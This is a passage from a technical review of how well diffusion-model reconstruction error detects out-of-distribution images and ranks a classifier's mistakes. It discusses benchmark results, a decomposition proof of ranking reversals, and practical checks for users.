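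Broad training data make detection unreliable even when the OOD images look very different from the ID images. With ImageNet photographs at 64 by 64 pixels as the ID set, DDPM-OOD scored 0.208 on house numbers and 0.570 on close-up pictures of textures. LMD scored 0.901 on the house numbers and 0.486 on the textures.

Larger images alone do not solve the problem. For a model trained on faces at 256 by 256 pixels, LMD scored 0.485 on animal faces and 0.552 on microscope images, even though microscope images are easy to tell apart from faces. DDPM-OOD, by contrast, had near-perfect results on medical images, where the larger size seemed to help.

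### Comparing it with classifier scores

Neither Graham and colleagues nor Javid and colleagues included a classifier-based baseline, so their results cannot show whether the MSP of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier would detect CIFAR-100 images better than DDPM-OOD does. That comparison is worth running first for anyone who already has such a classifier, because DDPM-OOD's score of 0.618 is low.

A diffusion model learns from unlabelled images and has to model everything in them, including backgrounds and textures, while a classifier learns from labels which differences matter for telling the classes apart. This may help the classifier notice an image that fits none of its classes, but can also cause it to miss a difference. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier might confidently call a pickup truck from CIFAR-100 a truck. To compare the two kinds of score fairly, readers need to know which methods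 used labels, because a user without labels cannot train the classifier.

Labels also make stronger scores than MSP possible. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many ways of measuring a classifier's uncertainty, using a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet. On far-OOD images, which were textures and photographs of plants, the single-classifier baseline did clearly worse than a deep ensemble, which combines several separately trained classifiers and treats their disagreement as a sign of unfamiliar input. The benchmark also includes two near-OOD datasets, SSB-hard and NINCO.

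The two studies' results can't be compared directly, even though both use ImageNet and textures. Javid and colleagues used much smaller versions of the images, and the choice of test images and training runs can change an AUROC by more than the difference between two methods. A direct comparison would require computing both kinds of score on the same images.

### Satellite images before and after floods

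Le Bellier and Audebert (2024) made such a comparison in *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, using SpaceNet 8, a collection of satellite images taken before and after floods in Germany and Louisiana. They cut the images into 256-by-256-pixel patches and, for each region, trained a diffusion model on unlabelled pre-flood images. They also trained a segmentation model on labelled images to classify each pixel as road, building or background.

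They ran three tests in each region:

- **Before and after:** pre-flood images are ID and post-flood images are OOD.
- **Visible flooding:** images with a flooded road or building are OOD, and all others are ID, including post-flood images of dry areas.
- **Change of region:** pre-flood images from the other region are OOD.

Le Bellier and Audebert's detector, ODEED, relies on inversion, so its score depends on errors that the sampler's coarse steps introduce. The sampler took 20 steps, or 5 at low noise levels. Le Bellier and Audebert compared ODEED with ordinary one-step denoising and with several scores from the segmentation model.

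The table gives the AUROCs for some of these. Maximum class probability is the segmentation model's version of MSP. The nearest-neighbour score measures how far an image's features in the segmentation model are from those of the training images.

| Test | Region | Maximum class probability | Nearest neighbours | One-step denoising, LPIPS | ODEED, pixel error | ODEED, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
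| Before and after | Germany | 0.526 | 0.519 | 0.745 | 0.656 | 0.879 |
| Before and after | Louisiana | 0.411 | 0.764 | 0.909 | 0.690 | 0.945 |
| Visible flooding | Germany | 0.674 | 0.701 | 0.605 | 0.836 | 0.753 |
| Visible flooding | Louisiana | 0.610 | 0.543 | 0.768 | 0.869 | 0.641 |
| Change of region | Germany | 0.698 | 0.936 | 0.796 | 0.412 | 0.543 |
| Change of region | Louisiana | 0.477 | 0.809 | 0.821 | 0.609 | 0.683 |

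On both flood tests, the best version of ODEED clearly beat maximum class probability. In the before-and-after test, with the threshold set to accept 95% of pre-flood images, ODEED with LPIPS wrongly accepted 20.5% of the post-flood images in Germany and 24.6% in Louisiana. Maximum class probability wrongly accepted more than 98% in both regions.

The best measure of reconstruction error depends on the test. LPIPS works better when the whole image looks different, as it may after a change of season or light, while pixel error works better for local flooding. A user who chose pixel error in advance would have scored 0.690 on the Louisiana before-and-after test, below the nearest-neighbour score.

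The best noise level also varied with the test and the distance. Le Bellier and Audebert tuned it on a held-out validation set. If that set included flood images, the results apply to users who already have examples of what they want to detect.

The visible-flooding test probably included only about 15 flooded images from Germany and 35 from Louisiana, since almost all of its reported false-acceptance rates are multiples of 1/15 and 1/35, respectively. If so, a single image would change the German rate by nearly seven percentage points. The labels also count a flooded field as dry if it contains no road or building.

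ODEED detected a change of region poorly, and the nearest-neighbour score did much better in both regions. Le Bellier and Audebert suspect that, at low noise levels, the diffusion model generalises well enough to reconstruct images from elsewhere. Consistent with this, when they applied the model trained on German images to the before-and-after test in Louisiana, ODEED with LPIPS scored 0.946, compared with 0.945 for the local model. The score apparently depended on a general difference between pre-flood and post-flood images, and hardly on whether the model had been trained on that region. Such a model can be used in a new region, but it needs a new threshold there because the scores of ID and OOD images both shift.

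### Where brightness was enough

Before the flood tests, Le Bellier and Audebert tried an easier task, cloud detection. They used a diffusion model trained on 8,000 cloud-free satellite images and treated images with more than 10% cloud cover as OOD. Their simple baseline was the average brightness of the image, since clouds are bright.

| Score | AUROC | Cloudy images accepted when 95% of cloud-free images are accepted |
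|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 0.883 | 41.6% |
| One-step denoising, pixel error | 0.851 | 29.1% |
| One-step denoising, LPIPS | 0.843 | 29.2% |

Brightness ranked the images slightly better overall and tracked the amount of cloud more closely. It was enough for sorting images from clearest to cloudiest. But at the strict threshold in the last column, the diffusion model let through fewer cloudy images, a difference that AUROC alone would not show. A user who needs to avoid rejecting many clear images might therefore still prefer the diffusion model.

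The flood tests did not include a brightness baseline. Water, season and light can all change the average colour of a satellite image, so a simple colour statistic might have explained part of ODEED's success in the before-and-after test.

### An intensity histogram for medical scans

*Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim, 2023) describes an entry to a medical OOD challenge that includes a detector that needs little computation. The challenge provided 800 brain MRI scans, 550 abdominal CT scans, and three toy example anomalies for each body region, which the organisers made by inserting a sphere of uniform brightness into a scan.

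A histogram counts how many points in a scan have each brightness. Real tissue varies, so its counts spread over many values, but a uniform sphere puts all its points into a single one. The histogram detector uses this difference:

1. Compute the average histogram of the training scans, with 4,096 brightness values, and the standard deviation of each count.
2. Look for a count in the new scan that lies more than four standard deviations above the training average.
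3. Mark all points with that brightness as the anomaly, and remove small stray patches.

The scan goes on to a diffusion detector based on DDPM-OOD only if the previous check finds nothing. The detector adds noise up to step 200 of 1,000, reconstructs the scan one slice at a time and compares the result with the original. It flags the scan if any point differs too much after smoothing.

The histogram reliably found the uniform spheres, so that kind of anomaly can be detected without a diffusion model. But Huijben and colleagues designed the detector around those few toy examples, so the result is narrow. They also ran the two detectors in sequence instead of comparing them on the same scans, so the study does not show which would perform better.

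Huijben and colleagues tested the diffusion detector on 40 held-out scans of each body region and on copies damaged in five ways, each at two strengths. The detector easily found blurred scans and scans with artificial uneven brightness. It did much worse on scans with stretched anatomy, swapped patches or blacked-out slices. It correctly accepted all the undamaged brain scans and 96% of the undamaged abdominal ones. These results may somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because the researchers chose step 200 after experiments on the same damaged scans.

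They attribute the missed deformations to a lack of anatomical awareness. Their model processes each slice separately, so it cannot directly check whether neighbouring slices fit together, and they recommend models that cover several slices or the whole volume. The histogram detector ignores completely black points because every scan has a large black background, so it also misses blacked-out slices. A simpler remedy for these may be to look for an empty slice between two filled ones, which would take almost no computation.

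## Checking whether the ranking reverses

OOD inputs can have lower reconstruction errors than ID inputs, which reverses the ranking. In the two worst cases that Javid and colleagues measured, single-step pixel error on SVHN house numbers had an AUROC of 0.148 for a CIFAR-10 model and 0.122 for a CIFAR-100 model. A user who rejected images with unusually high errors would have accepted nearly every house number.

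Javid and colleagues prove that even a perfect denoiser can rank the two sets in the wrong order, so poor training does not explain these results.

### Two causes of error

A denoiser trained on forests may make a smaller error on a noisy photograph of a house number on a plain wall than on a noisy photograph of a forest. The noise hides the individual leaves, so even this denoiser can only estimate them. The wall is easy to restore because averaging neighbouring pixels removes most of the noise on any flat surface.

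The proof separates this effect from the effect of unfamiliarity. It compares two ideal denoisers at one noise level. D_ID is trained on the ID data and produces the score. D_OOD is trained on the OOD data and serves only as a reference, since a user would not normally have it. V_ID is the average squared error of D_ID on ID images, and V_OOD is the average squared error of D_OOD on OOD images. Each measures how hard a set of images is to denoise with the ideal denoiser for that set.

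The derivation has four steps:

1. For ID images, the average reconstruction error is V_ID by definition.
2. For an OOD image x, split the difference between the image and its reconstruction into two parts: x − D_ID = (x − D_OOD) + (D_OOD − D_ID).
3. Square both sides and average. The product of the two parts averages to zero. For any given noisy image, D_OOD is the mean of the OOD images that could have produced it, so x − D_OOD averages to zero while D_OOD − D_ID stays fixed.
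4. The average error on OOD images is therefore V_OOD + M, where M is the average squared distance between the outputs of the two denoisers on noisy OOD images.

Subtracting the ID error gives the gap:

OOD error − ID error = (V_OOD − V_ID) + M

OOD images get a lower average error than ID images if they are so much easier to denoise that the difference in difficulty, V_OOD − V_ID, is negative and larger in magnitude than the mismatch term M. M itself cannot be negative, because it is an average of squares.

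Better training cannot remove the ranking reversals, because they occur in a formula that already assumes an ideal denoiser. A larger network or more training data would only bring a real model closer to that ideal.

The formula also rules out a reversal, meaning a negative average gap, when the OOD images are at least as hard to denoise as the ID images. Swapping the roles of the two datasets changes the sign of the difficulty term but leaves the mismatch non-negative, so the average gap cannot be negative in both directions at the same noise level. This fits the results for single-step pixel error, where a model trained on house numbers detected CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.993, although the CIFAR-10 model failed badly at detecting house numbers.

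The formula describes average errors, while AUROC depends on how individual images rank by error. Images from the group with the higher average error usually rank higher too, but a few images with very large errors can raise a group's average without changing the ranking much.

### A worked example with one number

Suppose each input is a single number drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0. The variance is 1 for ID inputs and 0.25 for OOD inputs. The squared signal and noise scales, α² and β², are both 0.5.

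The ideal ID denoiser multiplies the noisy number by about 0.71. On average, this returns half of the original number x, and the missing half adds x²/4 to the squared error. The noise adds another 0.25. The expected error is therefore 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for ID numbers and 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 for OOD numbers, a gap (OOD minus ID) of −0.1875.

The decomposition gives the same result:

| Term | Calculation | Value |
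|---|---|---|
| V_ID | 1 / (1/1 + 1) | 0.5 |
| V_OOD | 1 / (1/0.25 + 1) | 0.2 |
| Difference in difficulty | 0.2 − 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Mismatch | 0.18 × 0.625 | 0.1125 |
| Gap | −0.3 + 0.1125 | −0.1875 |

In the mismatch row, 0.18 is the squared difference between the two denoisers' multipliers (about 0.71 and 0.28), and 0.625 is the variance of the noisy OOD numbers.

Changing the noise level does not help. At every level, the expected error is a constant plus a positive multiple of x², so numbers near 0 score lowest. If the user averages over enough noise draws, the AUROC is about 0.30 at any level.

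The reversal is far more severe in high dimensions. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 such numbers, all independent. The average error per number is then 0.5 for ID images and 0.3125 for OOD images. The ID average has a standard deviation of only about 0.006 across images, so practically every OOD image scores below every ID image, and the AUROC is close to 0.

The ranking reverses here because the OOD inputs have a narrower spread than the ID inputs, and a spread in an unexpected direction doesn't have the same effect. Suppose each input has two numbers, with variances of 1 and 0.25 for ID inputs and 0.25 and 1 for OOD inputs. The total variance is the same for both, but the gap is now about +0.29, so the ranking is correct on average. Because the second number varies little in the training data, the denoiser pulls it strongly towards 0, which produces a large error when an OOD input varies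 there. Reconstruction error therefore works well for OOD inputs that vary in ways the training data do not, but poorly for those that only vary less than the training data.

### An OOD set between two training clusters

The narrow Gaussian is arguably barely out-of-distribution. Its numbers lie near 0, where training numbers are most common, so accepting any one of them seems reasonable. Javid and colleagues give a second example that avoids this problem. The ID data lie on two parallel sheets, and the OOD data lie on the plane midway between them, where there are no training data.

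With light noise, it is still clear which sheet an ID input came from, so the denoiser returns it there. It also pulls OOD inputs towards one of the sheets, so they get large errors. With heavy noise, an input could have come from either sheet, so the denoiser's best estimate is the average of the two possibilities, which lies near the midplane. This moves ID inputs away from their sheets and leaves OOD inputs almost where they started.

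The toy case from the first section is the simplest version of this example. The training values −1 and +1 are the two sheets, and the foreign number 0 is the midplane. With a signal scale of 1, an ideal single denoising step gives these expected squared errors:

| Noise level | ID numbers, −1 and +1 | OOD number, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

The order is already slightly reversed at a noise level of 1, and at 2 the ID error is more than four times the OOD error. Unlike in the Gaussian example, the user can restore the correct order by adding less noise. How much less depends on the distance between the sheets, which is hard to know for real images.

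Javid and colleagues also simulated clusters in 16 dimensions. With four clusters and a noise level of 2, spreading each cluster along more directions lowered the AUROC of reconstruction error from about 0.61 to 0.30. The ranking reversed when the OOD data were compact, and increasing their spread restored the correct order. With two clusters, the ranking reversed only at higher noise levels. More varied training data therefore seem to make reversal more likely, which may help explain why DDPM-OOD failed on house numbers when trained on ImageNet photographs.

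At the highest noise levels, the gap in single-step pixel error approaches the total pixel variance of the OOD set, minus that of the ID set, plus the squared distance between the two average images. A user with sample OOD images can compute all three before training a diffusion model. If the result is negative, ID images will have a higher average error than OOD images under very heavy noise. A positive result does not rule out a reversal at lighter noise.

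### Measuring the two terms on house numbers

Javid and colleagues tested whether the same explanation holds for real images, using their two most strongly reversed pairs: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each paired with SVHN house numbers. They used a denoiser trained on house numbers as a substitute for D_OOD. To estimate the mismatch, they gave this denoiser and the CIFAR denoiser the same noisy house numbers and measured the squared difference between their outputs.

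House numbers were easier to denoise than CIFAR photographs, even when each set had its own denoiser. The difficulty term was therefore negative on both pairs. The mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of it, depending on the pair and the noise level, so the house numbers had a lower average error in every case.

The formula assumes ideal denoisers, so the researchers checked how well it described trained ones. The sum of the two estimated terms was within 1.3% of the observed gap at noise levels up to 0.34, and within 8.3% at all levels tested. This is good evidence that ease of denoising caused these two reversals, but it does not establish the cause of every poor result, because the researchers chose pairs with severe reversals.

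Ordinary autoencoders fail in a similar way. Graham and colleagues found that autoencoders detect OOD images better when the training images have simpler textures than the OOD images. When the training images are more complex, autoencoders can rebuild simpler OOD images with little error, and the one they trained on faces had an AUROC of 0.027 on house numbers. Simple images are therefore a problem for reconstruction in general, and switching to a diffusion model does not automatically solve it.

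### Why DDPM-OOD still detects house numbers

On the same two pairs, DDPM-OOD scored 0.944 and 0.870. Unlike the raw score, it runs full denoising chains and combines pixel error with LPIPS.

Full chains can help because they return a single sample instead of an average. In the toy case, an ideal random chain always ends at −1 or +1, so the foreign number 0 always has an error of 1. At a noise level of 1, the ID numbers have an expected error of 0.90, so the chain restores the ranking that a single step reversed. But at a noise level of 2, the expected ID error rises to 1.59 and the ranking reverses again.

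LPIPS appears to matter more than full chains. When Graham and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model on house numbers, pixel error still reversed the ranking with full chains, while LPIPS alone worked almost perfectly. They did not test a CIFAR-100 model, but LPIPS probably explains the result there too.

The decomposition does not apply to LPIPS. Its proof relies on the denoiser returning the mean, which is the best guess under squared pixel error but not under a distance between network activations. LPIPS can therefore rank images correctly where pixel error reverses the ranking, but this is not guaranteed. DDPM-OOD's failure with the ImageNet model shows that adding LPIPS and full chains does not always correct the ranking.

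### Images made by diffusion models

Generated images can also have unusually low reconstruction error. A synthetic portrait is OOD under the definition used here because it does not come from the camera that took the training photographs. Yet a generative model may reconstruct it more accurately than a real photograph, because the portrait already has the properties that such models give their images.

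Some detectors of synthetic images use this effect by treating a low error as a sign that an image is synthetic. *AEROBLADE* (Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer, 2024) does this for latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed version of the image and then use a decoder to turn the result into pixels. The detector skips the denoiser, passes an image through the model's encoder and decoder, and measures how much the image changes. The change tends to be small if the same decoder produced the image.

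Ricker and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 real images and 1,000 images from each of seven text-to-image models, including versions of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. They computed each image's error with three autoencoders and kept the lowest. When they set the threshold so that 5% of real images were falsely flagged, the detector caught between 96.3% and 99.9% of each model's images.

Those results used one layer of LPIPS. Plain pixel error was much less reliable, with average precision between 0.534 and 0.886. A random ranking would score about 0.5 because the sets are equal in size.

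This is only indirect evidence about the denoiser. Ricker and colleagues also tried adding part of the denoising process by running a deterministic sampler towards noise and back. One or two steps made almost no difference to detection, and more steps noticeably worsened it. For latent diffusion models, at least, the effect seems to come mainly from the autoencoder.

DIRE, an earlier detector, uses the full denoising process and assumes that a diffusion model reconstructs generated images more accurately than real ones. It maps an image to noise and back, subtracts the result from the original, and gives the difference image to a trained classifier. DIRE's developers reported nearly perfect detection, but Ricker and colleagues found a bias in the published data. The difference images for real photographs were saved as JPEGs, which lose some detail, while those for generated images were saved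 as lossless PNGs.

With the files as published, the classifiers were at least 99.6% accurate. Ricker and colleagues then converted the difference images for the generated pictures to JPEG, at the same quality as those for the real pictures, and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell to about 50%, because the classifiers labelled nearly every image as real. They had evidently learned to recognise the file format. The finding undermines the reported accuracy but does not disprove the premise, since a classifier trained on files all stored the same way might still find a difference between real and generated images.

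Anyone testing reconstruction error should store the ID and OOD images, and any intermediate files, in the same format and at the same quality. Whether high or low error should trigger a warning also depends on the detector's purpose. A detector that rejects only images with high error may accept synthetic images more readily than real ones.

### A recent method that assumes the ranking is correct

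Despite these results, some researchers treat a low error as proof of familiarity. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses reconstruction error in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns how to choose actions from a fixed record of past behaviour. The system may overestimate the value of actions missing from the record, so it needs a way to recognise them.

Wang and colleagues train one diffusion model on the recorded actions and another on the recorded states. They add a random amount of noise to a proposed action, denoise it in one step and measure the error. If the error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data, they treat the action as OOD. They describe the error as "directly measuring conformity to the data manifold", the region the training data occupy.

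The two-sheet example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the recorded drivers always steered left or right around an obstacle, and the proposed action is to drive straight ahead. With light noise, the denoiser would pull the action to one side, and the error would be large. With heavy noise, it would return roughly the average of left and right, which is straight ahead, and the error would be small. The method draws its noise level from the whole training schedule, so it may sometimes use a level at which the dangerous action has a small error.

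This failure is possible, but Wang and colleagues did not observe it. Results from photographs may not apply here, because an action usually consists of a few numbers and the denoiser also receives the current state. In a one-dimensional navigation task, Wang and colleagues mapped the error over every combination of state and action. Such a map is a good way to look for unfamiliar regions with low error, but it is feasible only when the inputs have very few dimensions.

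Javid and colleagues also tested a detector that combines reconstruction error with a second measurement on recorded robot movements. It recognised random movements almost perfectly. However, when the training data mixed a broad range of skill levels and the OOD data came from a single medium-skilled policy, its AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.58. The OOD movements resembled a subset of the training data, much as the narrow Gaussian lies inside the wide one.

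### Three checks before relying on the score

The first check is to score very smooth images, such as plain grey squares, gentle colour gradients and heavily blurred copies of ID validation images, and compare their scores with those of the untouched validation images. The smooth images take only a few minutes to make. If a grey square scores lower than most of the validation images, the detector will probably also accept other plain inputs, such as a view through fog or an image from a covered camera.

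If the score falls steadily when the same images are blurred at increasing strengths, it is tracking simplicity. Recording the result separately for each noise level and distance measure helps because, in a detector that averages them, a good result in one can hide a reversal in another.

The next check compares the score with the size of the compressed image file. Compression saves more space on simple images, so file size is a rough measure of complexity. Ricker and colleagues used it in this way, saving 128-by-128-pixel patches as JPEG files at quality 50. For real images, the more complex patches had higher reconstruction errors. The trend was much weaker for generated images. Their experiment used an autoencoder, but the same measurement works for a diffusion model:

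1. Resize all ID validation images to the same dimensions and save them in the same format at the same quality.
2. Compute the rank correlation between file size and reconstruction error. It is 1 if the two orders agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.
3. If sample OOD images are available, save them in the same way and compute the AUROC of file size alone.
4. Compare the reconstruction errors of ID and OOD images that have similar file sizes.

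A strong positive correlation in the second step means that simple OOD images may score too low. If the OOD files are also much larger than the ID files and file size alone separates them well, a good result may mean that the diffusion model is detecting little more than complexity. The last step tests whether the score still works when complexity is roughly equal.

The remaining check is to look at both tails of the score distribution. Most detectors reject only unusually high errors, but in the high-dimensional Gaussian example every OOD image has an unusually low one. Plotting the scores of new inputs against those of ID validation images will reveal a cluster at the low end. A user can then inspect the lowest- and highest-scoring images.

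A detector can also reject both extremes, as the typicality test does for likelihood. This protects against reversal at some cost in ordinary cases. The table assumes bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier conversion of AUROC, and compares rejecting the highest 5% of ID scores with rejecting the highest 2.5% and the lowest 2.5%:

| Position of the average OOD score | OOD images caught, high scores only | OOD images caught, both tails |
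|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above the ID average | 64% | 52% |
| 2 standard deviations below the ID average | under 0.1% | 52% |

The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers is 0.148. By the same rough calculation, a detector that flags only high scores would catch under 0.1% of the house numbers, and one that flags both tails would catch about 32%.

Reversing the sign of the score would be a worse remedy. It would raise the AUROC of single-step pixel error on house numbers from 0.148 to 0.852, but lower it on faces from 0.827 to 0.173 with the same CIFAR-10 model. A user who does not know which kind of OOD image to expect cannot choose the right sign.

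Checking both tails still misses OOD images with ordinary errors. If an image's mismatch with the training data raises the error almost exactly as much as its ease of denoising lowers it, the ID and OOD scores overlap, and no high or low threshold will separate them. With a CIFAR-100 model, for example, single-step pixel error had an AUROC of 0.524 on CIFAR-10 photographs. Detecting such images requires other information, such as the denoiser's uncertainty about which clean image produced the noisy one.

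## Testing whether it ranks a classifier's mistakes

The results so far concern OOD inputs, so ranking a classifier's mistakes needs its own test. A preliminary literature search found no study that runs this test with diffusion reconstruction error and a separate classifier, though one may exist. For now, the evidence is indirect and comes from other confidence scores and other kinds of reconstruction.

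### Running the test

The test needs a classifier, a diffusion model and a set of labelled ID images:

1. Freeze the classifier, so that the set of mistakes stays the same for every score.
2. Collect labelled ID images that neither the classifier nor the diffusion model saw in training.
3. For each image, record the reconstruction error, the MSP and whether the classifier's answer is wrong.
4. Compute the AUROC and AURC of both scores for wrong answers against right ones.
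5. On half of the images, fit one logistic regression that predicts mistakes from MSP alone and another that uses both scores. Compare the two on the other half.

The second step matters because the classifier and the diffusion model may both do unusually well on their own training images. If the test set included some of those images, the classifier would make few mistakes on them and the diffusion model would reconstruct them with low error. The score would then seem to rank mistakes even if it could not do so on new images.

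The number of mistakes limits how precisely the AUROC can be measured. A classifier that is 95% accurate makes about 50 mistakes on 1,000 images. With so few, an uninformative score would have an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58 in 19 tests out of 20. With 10,000 images and 500 mistakes, the range narrows to between 0.47 and 0.53.

Researchers disagree about which measure to prefer. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC because it reflects the classifier's accuracy as well as the ranking. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, prefer AUROC because AURC depends on accuracy. An ensemble is usually more accurate than a single classifier, so it can have a lower (better) AURC even if it is no better at spotting its own mistakes. Freezing the classifier removes most of this disagreement because all the scores are then compared at the same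 error rate.

To compare scores across classifiers, a user can subtract the AURC of a perfect ranking, which leaves the excess AURC. In the earlier example with five predictions, the AURC was about 0.16 and a perfect ranking would have given 0.09, so the excess was about 0.07.

The fifth step is more useful because it tests whether the score improves on MSP, which anyone with a classifier already has. A score that ranks mistakes well can still add nothing if it finds the same mistakes as MSP, and even a weaker score can help if it finds mistakes that the classifier made with high confidence.

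### Why success is not to be expected

Many mistakes happen near the boundary between two classes, where the evidence for both is about equal. Images there need not be unusual or hard to reconstruct. The diffusion model learns without labels, so it has no information about where the boundary lies.

Reconstruction error can rank a classifier's mistakes badly, as a small example shows. Suppose each input is a number x drawn from a standard Gaussian, and x belongs to class A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). The best classifier predicts A when x is positive and B when it is negative. If the squared signal and noise scales are both 0.5, as in the earlier Gaussian example, the expected reconstruction error is 0.25 + x²/4.

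| Input | Chance that the classifier is wrong | MSP | Expected reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 or −1 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 or −2 | 2% | 0.98 | 1.25 |

The number 0 is both the most typical input and the one on which the classifier can only guess. Reconstruction error is lowest at 0 and rises as the classifier becomes more reliable. MSP ranks the mistakes with an AUROC of about 0.74. Reconstruction error ranks the inputs in exactly the opposite order, so its AUROC is about 0.26.

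Reconstruction error might rank a classifier's mistakes better when few inputs lie between the classes. In the toy case with training values at −1 and +1, a number near 0 has a large error under light noise. If the two values were two classes, an occasional ID input between them would be hard to reconstruct and to classify. The ranking would work only at a suitable noise level, since heavy noise reverses the order of the errors in that example.

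Cluttered photographs could also produce a positive result, because they are harder to denoise than plain ones and may be harder to classify too. But this correlation would depend on the dataset, and it would not hold for images like the blurred cat.

Scores based on how typical an input is cannot detect some mistakes. If a husky looks exactly like a typical wolf, a diffusion model trained on both animals will reconstruct it well, and the classifier will confidently call it a wolf.

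### The record of MSP

MSP performed best overall in the broad comparison by Jaeger and colleagues. In the same year, Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on ID medical images only. Their six datasets included microscope images of kidney cells, chest X-rays and retinal photographs, at resolutions from 28 by 28 to 512 by 512 pixels. None of the more advanced scores consistently beat the plain softmax output.

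The medical comparison included several scores that earlier researchers had shown to improve OOD detection or calibration. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that such scores are not necessarily better at finding mistakes on ID images. Even an excellent OOD result for reconstruction error therefore gives little reason to expect it to rank mistakes well.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gives more recent figures for MSP on classifiers trained on ImageNet. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on ordinary validation images and the AUROC of MSP for ranking their mistakes on three sets of images. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of object. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that its creators selected because an earlier classifier got them wrong.

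| Classifier | Accuracy, ordinary images | AUROC, ordinary images | AUROC, ImageNet-R | AUROC, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 85.8% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.5% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Swin-B | 85.3% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

MSP is a strong baseline on ordinary images, but a threshold that rejects 5% of right answers would catch only about half of the mistakes. This estimate applies the rough conversion used earlier to an AUROC of 0.88. On ImageNet-A, the same calculation suggests that MSP would catch about 17% of mistakes for ViT-B/16 and 7% for ResNet-50.

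A second score would be most useful on images like those in ImageNet-A. But that set is deliberately difficult, and its photographs do not come from the training distribution, so success there would not show that a score ranks mistakes on ordinary in-distribution images.

### What an incremental test looks like

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, carried out the kind of test that reconstruction error still needs. They studied a different score, perturbation consistency, which rests on the idea that a trustworthy answer should survive a small change to the image. The method makes six altered copies of each image:

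- one rotated by two degrees
- one slightly brighter
- one with slightly more contrast
- one with faint noise
- one slightly blurred
- one saved as a JPEG

It then runs the classifier on each copy. The score combines how often the predicted class stays the same with how little the top probability changes.

The method did worse than MSP in all 16 combinations of four convolutional networks and four datasets, although it seemed at least as promising as reconstruction error because it is based directly on the classifier's behaviour. Its average AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for MSP, and its average AURC was 0.071, compared with 0.055. It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

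Kalita and Singh then tested whether consistency improved a logistic regression that used MSP and the margin, which is the gap between the classifier's two highest raw outputs. Adding the share of unchanged answers raised the AUROC by 0.001, but also adding the movement of the top probability brought it to 0.001 below the original value.

A second opinion would be most valuable on answers with an MSP of at least 0.90. About 600 images per run met that threshold, with 15 mistakes among them. On these images, the share of unchanged answers had an AUROC of 0.508, which is practically chance. The full consistency score reached 0.692, but the margin did better, at 0.773.

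The mathematics explains the lack of a gain. Kalita and Singh prove that an alteration can change the classifier's answer only if the margin, the gap between the top two raw outputs, is at most √2 times the length of the change in the outputs. Suppose the top two outputs are 5 and 3, so the margin is 2. Lowering the first by 1 and raising the second by 1 closes the gap. The length of that change is √2, and √2 times √2 is 2, which equals the margin.

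Whether an answer changes therefore depends on the margin and on how far the outputs move. The classifier already provides the margin, so consistency can add information only if, among images with the same original outputs, the alterations move the outputs differently when the answer is wrong than when it is right.

To test this, the researchers sorted images into ten groups by margin and measured how well the size of the movement separated right answers from wrong ones within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, where 0.5 is chance, so consistency added almost no information beyond the margin.

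The same check works for reconstruction error:

1. Sort the ID test images into ten groups by MSP.
2. In each group with at least five right and five wrong answers, compute the AUROC of reconstruction error.
3. Average the results, giving more weight to larger groups.

An average clearly above 0.5 would be the first direct evidence in favour of reconstruction error, while an average near 0.5 would suggest that it adds little to MSP, even if its AUROC on the whole test set is high.

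### Where consistency did help

Perturbation consistency did better when something had made the classifier's confidence less reliable. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, its AUROC for ranking mistakes was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Most of the benefit came from the blurred copies. A score using only those copies had an AUROC of 0.878 on noisy images, compared with 0.753 for the margin.

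Kalita and Singh explain that blurring removes part of the noise, so if the classifier's answer changes, the noise probably caused the original answer. A diffusion model removes noise far better than a simple blur, so a user might try comparing the classifier's answers before and after diffusion denoising. That comparison would give a different score from reconstruction error, which doesn't use the classifier.

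The benefit did not transfer easily to new conditions. When the regression was fitted only on clean images, adding the consistency measures raised its AUROC on noisy images by 0.009. The gain reached 0.067 when the fitting data included other kinds of noise. A user would therefore need labelled examples of roughly the kind of problem they expect.

Consistency also helped against adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image's pixels to cause a mistake. On a mixture of clean and attacked images, consistency ranked mistakes with an AUROC of 0.87, while MSP had 0.32 because the attack made the classifier confident in its wrong answers.

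Test-time augmentation, a related method, averages the classifier's probabilities over several shifted or mirrored copies of an image. Even on clean images, the confidence of this average beat ordinary MSP for 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.939 compared with 0.920. In a broader set of 13 networks, it only matched MSP. It needs a few extra runs of the classifier and no diffusion model, so it is a sensible baseline for any test of reconstruction error.

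### Reconstructing the classifier's features

Shin and Kim's own detector, CANARY, is closer to a reconstruction method. Before choosing a class, a classifier turns an image into a list of features (768 numbers for ViT-B/16). Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main directions in which these features vary and can rebuild the list from those directions alone. The part it cannot rebuild, called the residual, is a reconstruction error in feature space.

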